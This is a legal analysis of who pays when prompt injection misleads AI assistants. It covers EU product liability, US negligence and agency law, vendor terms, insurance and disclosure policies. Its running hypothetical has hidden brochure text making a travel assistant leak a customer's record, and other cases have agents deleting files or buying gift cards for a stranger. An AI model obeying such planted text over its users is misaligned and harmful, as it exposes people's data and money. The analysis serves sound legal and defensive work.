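*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if nobody was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and EU member states must write its rules into national law. Older products are still covered by a 1985 directive, which is unclear about what counts as a product.

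An assistant already on sale can come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, because it then counts as a new product. Unless other safety rules set the threshold, a modification is substantial if it makes the product more dangerous and changes what it does in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee. Giving a question-answering assistant access to customer records and email could well qualify.

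Software now counts as a product however customers receive it. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) specifically mention software accessed through the cloud or by subscription. The travel assistant is therefore covered even if it exists only as a chat window on a website, a case the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover. Information isn't a product, however, so the contents of a brochure don't make the hotel the manufacturer of a defective product.

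| Company | Likely position under the directive | Its best defense |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Manufacturer of the assistant | The assistant was as safe as the public could expect |
| Travel company | Manufacturer only if it sells the assistant under its own name or substantially modifies it | It merely used somebody else's product |
| Model developer | Manufacturer of a component | The defect came from the assistant's design |
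| Connector vendor | Manufacturer of a component | The same, or that it supplied free, open-source software non-commercially |
| Cloud company | Possibly the provider of a related service, which counts as a component | Its service worked properly |
| Hotel | None, as the author of a brochure | Not needed |

A component maker is liable for damage if its defective component made the whole product defective. The manufacturer of the whole product is also liable for that damage if it put the component in or agreed to its inclusion, even when the component is open source and its developers are exempt. For example, if the software firm builds a volunteer's connector into a product it sells, the firm is liable for the connector's defects instead of the volunteer.

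The software firm has a stronger defence if the travel company adds its own connector. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an addition just by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. A firm that lets customers add any MCP connector could use this passage to avoid liability for the ones they add. The passage wouldn't help if the assistant itself were defective, for example because it let any connector's text trigger any tool.

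If a model's developer is based outside the EU, as many are, an injured person can also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

### When a weakness to injection is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A poisoned tool description is a foreseeable effect of connecting outside tools, so the software firm couldn't treat it as someone else's responsibility.

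A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line under the chat window saying that AI makes mistakes would not excuse the software firm if its assistant deleted people's files. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the firm wouldn't become liable just because a newer model resists injection more often than the one it chose.

Companies will probably argue that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection. The directive's defense for undiscoverable defects wouldn't apply, even if the defect can't be fixed, because it covers only defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, and language models' vulnerability to injected text is publicly known. The argument has more force earlier, when a court decides how much safety the public can expect. The public may not be entitled to a model that never obeys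 a planted sentence, but it can reasonably expect that one sentence in a brochure won't give a stranger control of everything the assistant can reach. Limits on the assistant's tools are therefore likely to matter more than the model's exact failure rate.

A product meant to prevent damage faces a stricter test, because courts must consider any failure to prevent it. If a vendor sells a filter as protection against prompt injection and an attack gets through, an injured person will probably rely on this rule.

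If the product is defective, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by blaming the person who planted the text. Article 13 of the directive applies this rule to any third party's act, and the recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. This is the directive's most important rule for prompt injection, since every indirect injection involves a third party. The injured person must still prove a defect. A court may also reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, for instance by carelessly failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

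When several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them. Suppose an injected instruction deletes a traveller's private photos, recovering them costs €400, and a court finds both the assistant and the model defective. The traveller can collect the full €400 from the software firm without working out how much of the fault was the model developer's. No contract can limit the traveller's rights, but the companies can claim from one another under national law.

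The traveller also gets help with evidence. If they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, they can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, which could include the prompt, the tool settings and the logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Even after disclosure, the court can presume a defect if one is likely but excessively difficult to prove, and the traveller doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can contest either presumption. The traveller has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

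### Harm that the product rules leave out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of private data. The recitals leave compensation for leaked data to data protection law. The table shows how these limits apply to defective assistants with various tools.

| What the injected instruction causes | Covered? | Reason |
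|---|---|---|
| The woman's booking record goes to a stranger | No | A privacy infringement alone isn't enough |
| The stranger uses the record to cheat her of €3,000 | Probably not | The loss is purely financial |
| The assistant cancels her flight, and she loses a €600 fare | Probably not | The loss is purely financial |
| It deletes her private photos, and recovery costs €400 | Yes | Private data was destroyed |
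| It deletes photos that she also uses for work | No | Data with any professional use is excluded |
| It turns off the heating in her holiday home, and the pipes burst | Yes | Her property was damaged |
| The leak causes a medically recognised anxiety disorder | Arguable | This is personal injury, but it follows from a privacy infringement |

For most customer-service assistants, the product rules will matter less than the GDPR, though those rules will become more important as companies give agents control over homes, vehicles and people's personal files. An ordinary contract claim also remains available, and would probably be the woman's best way to recover the lost €600 fare if she had booked through the travel company.

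### Negligence in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 82. California lets people claim a fixed sum when poor security exposes certain sensitive data, such as passport numbers, but in most cases the woman would have to sue for negligence. She would have to show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss the law compensates. State courts differ on all of these points, and many restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

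Her €3,000 loss does help her get into court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people seeking damages in federal court must show concrete harm, and that a risk of future harm alone isn't enough. A customer whose record reached the stranger, but who has suffered no harm since, would have a weaker case than in the EU.

A company would then argue that the real cause was a criminal's deliberate act. American courts sometimes accept this argument, particularly if the crime was unforeseeable. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a crime doesn't excuse a careless party if the risk of that crime is what made the party's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can't blame the burglar, because locks are meant to keep burglars out.

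The same reasoning applies well to the software firm. Developers limit what an assistant can look up and who it can send information to in order to contain a misled model, and security agencies and AI companies have published warnings about planted text. The hotel has a stronger defence, because it might have foreseen that someone would vandalise its brochure with a false price, but hardly that an edit would release customer records from another company's database.

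**Software as a product.** American plaintiffs can also try product liability, although courts have long hesitated to treat software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product claims over the Character.AI chatbot proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* says that if AI is a product, plaintiffs can argue that its design was defective or its warnings inadequate, and it expects such cases to reach the whole supply chain.

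In many states, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. This favours the model developer, which can reply that nobody knows how to build a model that is immune to injection. It is bad for the software firm, because the plaintiff can propose an assistant that can email only the address on file instead of anyone. But product claims, like those in the EU, usually don't cover purely financial losses, so the woman would probably still have to sue for negligence.

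**Hacking law.** The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims to sue, but it requires intentional access to a computer. Whoever typed the white sentence may well have intended such access, but the software firm didn't. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Senate subcommittee testimony in which law professor Paul Ohm argued that hacking laws are poorly suited to extending liability to autonomous agents.

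### Tools, agents and employers

In law, an "agent" is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. An employer is usually liable for harm an employee causes while doing the job, even if the employer was careful. If courts treated the assistant like an employee, the travel company would be liable for the leak without proof that it was negligent. Schneier (2026) argues for something close to this in *AI and Liability*. He wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise a company could escape liability for mistakes by replacing its staff with software.

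The other view is that an AI agent is a tool and the company that uses it answers for its own conduct, so the woman has to show what the company did wrong. The federal appeals court for the western states took this approach to the hacking statute in August 2026, in a dispute over a shopping agent made by Perplexity. Enterprise DNA (2026) quotes the court as calling an AI agent a "tool, not a person". Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that the court found Amazon unlikely to succeed in its hacking claim over the agent's access to customer accounts. That agent was acting for the users whose accounts it entered, whereas an injected assistant acts against the people whose data it holds, so a court might not reach the same result even if it also considers the assistant a tool.

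Courts may borrow from both approaches. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an agent authorised its conduct. In a prompt injection case, the answer depends on how broadly the court describes that conduct. The travel company authorised the assistant to look up records and send email, but not to send one customer's record to a stranger. Employers face the same problem when a con artist fools a clerk, and they often lose because the clerk was doing their job.

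The same analysis discusses a discrimination case against Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants. A court let the claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as the employers' agent, which meant Workday could be directly liable. This theory wouldn't have helped the woman much, because discrimination law has its own rules about employers' agents. It might be more useful to a job applicant whom a résumé screener rejected because of another candidate's hidden text.

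Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that each party is responsible for what it chooses to accept, whether the AI is a tool or an agent. The company that builds an agent could have rejected the model's reply, so it is responsible for acting on it, and the agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility. This fits the leak, because the software firm's code ran the tool calls and could have refused them. But Burgess also gives end users the final responsibility for using the service at all. That would be unfair to the guest who asked about parking, and it doesn't apply to the woman, who never used the assistant. The theory isn't law in any country, and it is mainly useful as an argument about control.

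### What the FTC's chair said

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), supported the tool view at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He objected to talk of agents that "break loose" and said that when someone tells a tool to do something, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that he also said audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrollable systems carrying out instructions someone had given them. Ferguson also suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that hide data breaches could extend to AI developers.

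Applied literally to the travel example, Ferguson's reasoning leads to the wrong person, because whoever wrote the white sentence told the tool to send the records. Ferguson was talking about companies that blame their own systems, and he didn't address instructions from outsiders. Hennis's reading is more useful for injection. He argues that liability depends on control, so the developer answers for the design, and the deployer answers for the access it granted and the supervision it provided.

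Ferguson has been wary of blaming developers for what other people do with their products. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency withdrew the order after he became chair. A model developer could cite his position if the FTC pursued the developer over text that someone else had planted. The position would be less helpful to a company that had connected the model to customer records.

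These were conference remarks, not a rule, and an FTC investigation wouldn't necessarily bring the woman any money. The agency has nevertheless opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The investigation reportedly covers their controls on agents and their handling of consumer data. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced; a private plaintiff would want the same logs.

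### Federal and state proposals

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best assured if "creators are liable for what they build and generate." But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing law is adequate and are unsure whether the blame lies with the company that built a model or the one that used it. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and that "no one could be liable under current law." His warning is most plausible for crimes that require intent. It applies less to the travel example, because negligence doesn't require intent.

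Three federal proposals would change the position of developers.

| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on the woman's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy | Make developers liable if they don't reasonably limit their models' hacking skills | Probably little, because the assistant used tools it had permission to use |
| Draft by Representative Trahan | Make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Potentially large, if "developer" includes the software firm and "harm" includes financial loss |
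| AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | Apply product liability standards to AI developers | It would help to settle whether software is a product |

The first two were still proposals in October 2026. The National Law Review lists defective design and failure to warn among the AI LEAD Act's grounds for liability. All three focus on developers, so state law would still mainly govern a company like the travel company, which bought the assistant and gave it access to its database.

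Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI itself caused the harm. The travel company therefore couldn't claim that the assistant acted on its own, but it could still argue that a stranger's planted text was the cause, which is the more natural defense after an injection. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging defective design and inadequate safeguards, and the outcome could affect what courts elsewhere require of model developers.

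### The closest rulings

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800. The airline's chatbot had told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, but the airline then refused it. According to Schneier, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument and held that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

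The ruling would help a guest who relied on planted misinformation. If a stranger changed the brochure to promise free parking and the assistant repeated it, the travel company couldn't avoid liability for the answer by blaming the assistant. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, for example by checking its hotels' files. Air Canada couldn't say that about its chatbot. The ruling would help the woman whose record leaked much less, because the assistant never told her anything. She could use only the tribunal's refusal to treat a chatbot as a separate party. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

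A regional court in Munich went further on 28 May, when it held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). The overviews had linked two publishing companies to fraud and subscription traps. The publishers said Google's AI had confused them with unrelated businesses. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and was liable only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and three weeks later Google asked them for more information.

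The court banned most of the statements and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that the overviews were Google's own content, so the legal protections for hosts and search engines didn't apply. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the overviews used their own wording, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the results themselves.

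In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds the false statements ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Suppose a stranger hides text on a review site that tells AI systems to describe a certain hotel as infested with bedbugs, and an AI summary repeats the claim in new words. The court's first and third reasons would apply in full, but the second would not, because the claim did appear in a source and the operator could say that it had summarised that source accurately. The hotel would still have a good chance of getting a court order to stop the operator from repeating the claim, since the other two reasons don't depend on where the falsehood originated.

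Damages would be harder to get, because the Munich case was about an interim injunction and German law generally requires fault before a court can award damages for this kind of wrong. The operator could argue that it was deceived despite taking reasonable precautions. The ruling is also about statements, while the woman's complaint is that somebody disclosed her data. She wouldn't need the ruling, because she can rely on the GDPR. The publishers couldn't rely on the GDPR, since it protects only natural persons. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, describes an emerging debate, so other courts may not follow Munich.

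Courts elsewhere have also been unreceptive to companies and agencies that blame their software. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes a New York case in which officials used an AI tool to classify descriptions of government grants without meaningful human review. The federal court rejected the government's attempt to blame the tool's vendor. The case concerned constitutional claims, not compensation for a leak, but a court could reject the same defense from a deployer that gave its assistant broad access and never checked it.

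None of these cases involved an injected instruction. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend notes that courts haven't settled whether extracting a company's hidden prompts by injection is lawful reverse engineering, though the firm expects courts to treat it as an improper way to obtain trade secrets. The closest thing to a ruling on injection is a sanction from a Connecticut court. A man suing the New York Bariatric Group hid text in a July 2026 filing that told any AI system reading it to rule in his favour. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and banned him from filing electronically, according to *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions* (Paganini, 2026). The judge could punish him directly because his name was on the filing, an advantage the woman in the travel example doesn't have.

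## Writing the division into contracts, terms of use and insurance

A court can order the travel company to pay the woman her €3,000 whatever its suppliers have promised. The contracts matter afterwards, when the travel company tries to recover the money from the software firm, and the firm from the companies that supply its model and tools. Those companies mostly sell on standard terms that a small customer can't negotiate.

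### What the AI companies' terms say

On its help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, as of July 2026, Google tells users that they are responsible for the agent's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". It also warns there that hidden instructions could make the agent send a user's emails to an outsider, and that its safeguards don't guarantee protection.

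A user can approve the agent's plan, watch it work and stop it. Google also aims to ask for confirmation before steps such as sending a message. Holding the user responsible is fair if they confirm a payment to an unfamiliar shop. It is much harder to defend if the agent emails private files without asking, because Gemini chooses which sites to visit and the user may be unable to see the planted text.

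OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, apply to consumers and businesses. They make users of its personal agents, called dots, responsible for "actions [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf", and require users to set limits and review what the agents do. The phrase "on your behalf" is open to dispute. If a planted instruction made an agent forward a user's tax records, the user could argue that it was acting for the attacker, and OpenAI could reply that an agent working under her account always acts on her behalf. Google's wording covers unexpected results, so it leaves less room for this dispute.

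Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective October 2025) make the user responsible for all inputs and actions. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no clause on agents, but they make business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and require them to decide where a person should review outputs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise* terms of December 2025 make the customer "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising agents, and for everything the agents do.

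The companies also limit what they would pay. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover consumers outside Europe. Its business agreement of May 2025 is useful for comparison, but a newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Google Cloud has separate rules for features it hasn't fully released.

| Terms | Warranty | Indemnity for the customer | Cap on the company's liability |
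|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers, January 2026 | None | None | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, businesses, May 2025 | Service matches its documentation | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' payments |
| Anthropic, consumers, October 2025 | None | None | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, businesses, November 2026 | None on how well the service works | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees |
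| Google Cloud, pre-release features, July 2026 | None | None | The usual cap or $25,000, whichever is lower |

Vendors often release agents first as previews, which give customers the least protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. Google Cloud advises customers not to process personal data with pre-release features, so the software firm should check the status of every feature that handles customer records.

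### Indemnities that run the other way

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, usually from third-party claims. None of the indemnities in the table specifically covers harm from injected instructions. Google Cloud likewise describes its indemnity for AI output as covering third-party intellectual property claims, and Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment concerns similar claims. Microsoft's shared responsibility pages give guidance on who does the work and contain no promise of compensation.

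Even a copyright claim could fall outside these promises if planted text caused the infringement. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the customer's inputs, and OpenAI excludes infringing output that comes from a third party's content.

The software firm may have to protect the model developer instead. Anthropic requires business customers to defend it against third-party claims "related to" their inputs. It defines inputs as anything that the customer or its users submit, so the hotel's brochure becomes an input when the software firm puts it into a prompt. If the woman sued Anthropic over the leak, the firm might have to pay for the defence and any judgment. The 12-month cap wouldn't help the firm, because it doesn't apply to indemnities. The firm could argue that her claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of the law or the contract. If so, the firm's duty would be reduced or removed.

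OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had a similar uncapped indemnity for claims related to a customer's applications or content. A software firm with any bargaining power should ask for an exception for claims caused by the model's failure to follow its developer's published rules.

OpenAI's warranty in that agreement might not help the firm. The firm could argue that a model breaks the Model Spec when it follows instructions in a tool result, but OpenAI calls the Spec a target, and a court might not treat it as documentation of the service.

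### Clauses for the software firm and the travel company

The two companies can negotiate more freely with each other.

The companies can attach to the contract their table of who owns each input and state that it overrides general wording. Otherwise, a clause that makes the travel company "responsible for Customer Data" might cover the brochure, because the travel company obtained it from the hotel. The software firm could fairly argue that its customer picked the hotels, but the travel company could reply with equal fairness that only the firm sees the text as it enters the prompt. The clause should therefore assign tasks: "The Supplier will remove text hidden from readers before adding a partner's document to a prompt. The Customer will accept documents only from the partners listed in Schedule 2."

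**Which sources the assistant may use.** OpenAI tells users not to enable an app unless they know and trust the application behind it. A contract that lists approved sources is clearer than one that permits only "trusted sources", which would fail in the travel example because the travel company trusted the hotel. The travel company should control the list, since it knows what guests need, but the firm should be able to object, since it knows what the tools can do. If the travel company overrules an objection, it can reasonably answer for that source's text, but the firm should still answer for any missing limits on the tools.

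**Notice of changes.** In May 2025, OpenAI promised business customers notice of any update that "materially reduces" the service's functionality. Customers then had five business days to decide whether to terminate. OpenAI could say it owed no notice of a new model that did everything better but followed planted instructions more often.

Suppliers have good reason to resist long notice periods, because some updates fix security flaws. One compromise is 30 days' notice before any change to the model, the fallback model, or a tool's description or permissions, with same-day notice of urgent fixes. The software firm can promise this only for changes it controls. For other changes, it can promise to pass on the supplier's notice within one business day.

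The travel company can't judge the assistant's resistance to injection without test results, but the firm may worry that detailed results would help attackers. Sharing them in confidence mostly addresses that concern. A promise of "industry-standard security testing" is too vague, because the firm could keep it by running a fixed set of old attacks. The contract should require tests of the finished assistant, with its real tools, against indirect injection by attackers who can revise their attempts. It should also require a new test after each change of model. General audit reports are a poor substitute. Those OpenAI offered in May 2025, for example, evaluated its security policies, procedures and controls.

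The firm also needs permission to test. Google Cloud lets customers run benchmark tests themselves but not through a third party. An injection test may count as a benchmark, so a firm that wants to hire outside testers should get written permission first.

**Access to logs.** "Reasonable access to logs" could mean only a transcript of the guest's chat, which would include the parking question but not the white sentence. The travel company needs the complete prompt, the source of each retrieved passage, details of every tool call, any approvals, and the name of the model that answered. The firm will object that such logs are expensive to store and contain confidential instructions and personal data. It can address these objections by keeping the logs for a fixed period, such as 12 months, and restricting access to named investigators.

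The firm should create these records itself. If it uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic normally has no access to the prompts or responses, although it may retain and review data from models it designates as "Covered Models".

**Time to report an incident.** A supplier that must report "promptly after confirming a breach" could investigate for two weeks without breaking its promise. It has a reason to want that time, because many alarms are false and a mistaken report can frighten customers. But the travel company has its own legal deadlines. A better clause requires a short first report within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, with details to follow. The clause should also cover manipulation that exposes no personal data, such as a brochure that makes the assistant favour one hotel.

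A software firm that earns €40,000 a year from a customer can't sensibly accept unlimited liability for 50,000 records. But if its liability is capped at €40,000, it has too little reason to spend money protecting them. The usual compromise is a separate, higher cap for data incidents that takes into account the number of records and the firm's insurance.

An exception for "security breaches" might not help the travel company. The firm could argue that nobody broke in, because the assistant sent the records with its own valid permissions. The contract should define a security incident to include "any disclosure or action caused by instructions in content that the assistant processed, whether or not anyone gained unauthorised access". It should also list the costs that count as direct losses, such as investigation, letters to customers and compensation, because many contracts exclude indirect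 losses. An exception may also lift only some of the limits on liability. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a breach of the company's promised security measures lifted the ban on indirect damages but not the 12-month cap.

### Promises that don't match along the chain

Suppose the software firm makes generous promises to win the travel company's business, and buys its model directly from Anthropic on standard terms.

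| What the firm promises the travel company | What Anthropic promises the firm |
|---|---|
| The assistant will never send a record to the wrong person | The service comes "as is" |
| 30 days' notice before any change of model | 30 days' notice of most changes to the terms, with no clause on model updates |
| Up to €1 million after a leak | Damages up to the past year's fees, excluding indirect losses |
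| Defence against claims by guests | Defence against intellectual property claims |

The firm has to cover any difference between the two columns. If it paid Anthropic €60,000 in the past year, it would bear at least €940,000 of a €1 million payment. A small firm might go bankrupt before paying, so its generous promise may be worth little to the travel company.

The firm can narrow the gap by promising things it controls, for example that its code will send booking details only to the address in the customer's file. The travel company can test that promise before signing.

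OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* are an agreement between OpenAI and the makers of apps and connectors, including those that use MCP. A company that adds one of these connectors to ChatGPT isn't a party to that agreement, so it may be unable to enforce it. If the company wants notice of changes or compensation, it needs its own contract with the connector's maker.

The travel company can also have a contract with the hotel. OpenAI requires merchants that send it product feeds to indemnify it, and limits its own liability to $1,000. A travel company could impose similar terms on hotels, but a family-run hotel couldn't pay for the loss of 50,000 records. It would be fairer to make the hotel pay up to a fixed amount if it let strangers edit its files or failed to check them for hidden text.

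Under Google Cloud's terms for resold services, Google isn't liable to the extent that the customer "has claimed damages" from the reseller for the same event. The wording doesn't require the reseller to have paid, so a software firm that bought its cloud services this way should take legal advice before claiming from a reseller that may be insolvent.

### What insurance may cover

Most existing policies predate AI agents, so cover often depends on how an insurer reads older wording.

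| Loss after an injection | Policy that might pay | Wording to check |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the leak and notifying customers | Cyber | Does the policy require unauthorised access? |
| The travel company's claim against the software firm | Technology errors and omissions | Does it exclude AI, or duties the firm accepted only by contract? |
| Money that the assistant sends to a fraudster | Crime, or cyber with fraud cover | Must the fraudster have deceived a person? |
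| Burst pipes after an agent turns off the heating | General liability | Does it exclude generative AI? |

A cyber policy that covers any unauthorised disclosure of personal data should cover the leak. A policy that covers only intrusions into a computer system is less likely to, for the same reason that the leak might fall outside a contract's "security breach" exception. Some insurers have addressed this directly. In 2024 the US cyber insurer Coalition (unrelated to the Coalition for Secure AI) introduced an endorsement that adds AI security events to its definition of a security failure.

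Other insurers have moved toward excluding AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for general liability policies that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for management and professional liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A software firm that sells AI assistants would get little protection from a professional policy with that exclusion. Because insurers choose whether to add such wording, two companies with the same type of policy may have very different cover.

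Insurers have also begun to write policies for AI itself. Armilla launched one with Lloyd's underwriters in 2025 that covers claims arising when an AI product performs worse than expected. That could suit an assistant whose accuracy declines over time, but it is less obviously suited to prompt injection, because the model may be as vulnerable as it was when the insurer assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also new in 2025, links insurance for agents to the AIUC-1 certification. Bregkou found that the second-quarter 2026 version of that standard lacked a control for separating instructions from data, which gives buyers reason to ask whether the policy names prompt injection.

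The insurance policy needs to cover what the software firm promises in the contract. Liability policies commonly exclude obligations that a company accepted by contract and wouldn't otherwise have had. If the firm guarantees that no injection will ever succeed, or accepts an unlimited indemnity, its insurer may refuse to pay for the extra liability. The firm should show its insurer the draft contract before signing, and the travel company should ask for the policy's exclusions as well as its limit.

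### Purchases by a misled agent

Suppose a shopper gives an agent a payment card and asks it to buy a suitcase, but hidden text on a web page makes the agent buy gift cards for a stranger. The AI companies' terms put this loss on the shopper. OpenAI makes users responsible for transactions made on their behalf and tells them to report errors promptly to their bank or payment provider.

Some shops take the same position. According to SlashGear, an AI agent's purchases count as the customer's own under Target's terms, although Target said customers could still return or exchange goods. A return would help a customer whose agent bought an unwanted suitcase, but it would hardly help one whose agent bought gift cards that the stranger has already spent.

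These terms don't decide whether the shopper's bank must refund the money. Visa and Mastercard have introduced systems for identifying agents and recording what a shopper approved, but no card network seems to have published a rule on who bears the loss when planted text misleads an agent. Until one exists, the refund depends on general payment law, and mainly on whether the shopper authorised the purchase.

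For credit cards, US law limits a cardholder's liability to $50 if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The bank would argue that the shopper gave the agent authority to buy things, while the shopper would argue that this authority covered only one suitcase. Debit cards are riskier for the customer, because US rules generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer handed over the means of access, until the customer tells the bank to stop. In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank must normally refund one that wasn't. Courts would still have to decide whether a general instruction to shop counts as consent to buying the gift cards.

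A shopper can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the agent a virtual card with a low limit, or by completing each payment personally. Google's Gemini may ask the user to take over and finalise a transaction. The user then sees the shop and the amount before paying, but has a weaker case for a refund after approving them.

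## Getting a reported flaw accepted and fixed

The travel company can make the software firm promise to fix flaws in the assistant, but many flaws are first found by outsiders who have no contract with any of the companies involved. Suppose a security researcher staying at the hotel finds the white sentence before any guest asks about parking. She could report it to the hotel, the travel company, the software firm, the connector vendor or the model developer, and each might reply that another of them is responsible. Their replies matter when dividing responsibility, because a company that accepts a report and changes its product has treated the flaw as its own.

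Many software companies publish a disclosure policy, which explains how to report a security flaw and which kinds of flaw are "in scope", meaning the company wants to hear about them. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports.

### What 264 vendors' policies cover

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines the policies of 264 AI vendors. The University of Edinburgh researchers took product lists in nine AI categories from the market research company Gartner and counted each vendor once. They included makers of models, applications and development platforms, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website, so the study covers companies like the software firm but not the travel company.

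The researchers searched bounty platforms, search results and each vendor's own site for its policy, and found 168 documents. Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI flaws, and the researchers sorted 422 passages from those vendors' policies by theme. Two researchers first coded the same 100 passages separately, and their agreement score was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

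Ninety-six vendors, or 36%, had no public way to report a flaw. 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than a contact address. Only 18% of all vendors mentioned AI flaws, compared with 48% of model makers. Piao and colleagues suggest that other vendors mention them less because many flaws in their products come from a model they don't control.

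The policies mentioned prompt injection 14 times, ten as in scope and four as out of scope. Flaws described by their effect, such as unauthorised access to data or unauthorised actions, were in scope in all 17 mentions. Jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, was in scope in only three of 11. A vendor might therefore accept a report that an outsider can read customer records but reject the same attack described in other terms.

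Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws of all kinds, not just prompt injection.

| Reason for exclusion | Vendors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown a real effect on security | 8 | Asana |
| The model is behaving as expected | 7 | Skyscanner |
| The result can't be reproduced reliably | 5 | Meta |
| The risk is low enough to accept | 4 | GitHub |
| The vendor can't fix it directly | 2 | OpenAI |

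A reporter can answer an objection about effect or reproducibility with better evidence. That won't persuade a vendor that regards the behaviour as normal or impossible to fix, because the vendor disagrees about whose problem it is. Google gave two reasons for excluding jailbreaks: they affect only the user's own session, and they may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason doesn't apply to indirect injection, where the attacker and the victim are different people.

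The study has limits, some of which its authors point out. It found only fourteen mentions, and if two of the ten favourable ones had been unfavourable, the share in scope would have fallen from 71% to 57%. The researchers couldn't see private bounty programmes, and their results may not apply to small vendors that build on another company's model, like the software firm. They also studied what vendors publish, which can differ from what vendors do. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had already fixed one that let an injected prompt run code.

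### Microsoft's severity table and EchoLeak

Microsoft rates a prompt injection "Critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim having to do anything. If the victim has to click at least once, the rating is "Important", the next level down. Microsoft separately lists injections that only influence the model's output, and doesn't consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability.

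By this standard, the leak from the travel assistant would probably be critical, since the guest only asked an ordinary question. A brochure that just made the assistant recommend one hotel would count as an injection that influences output.

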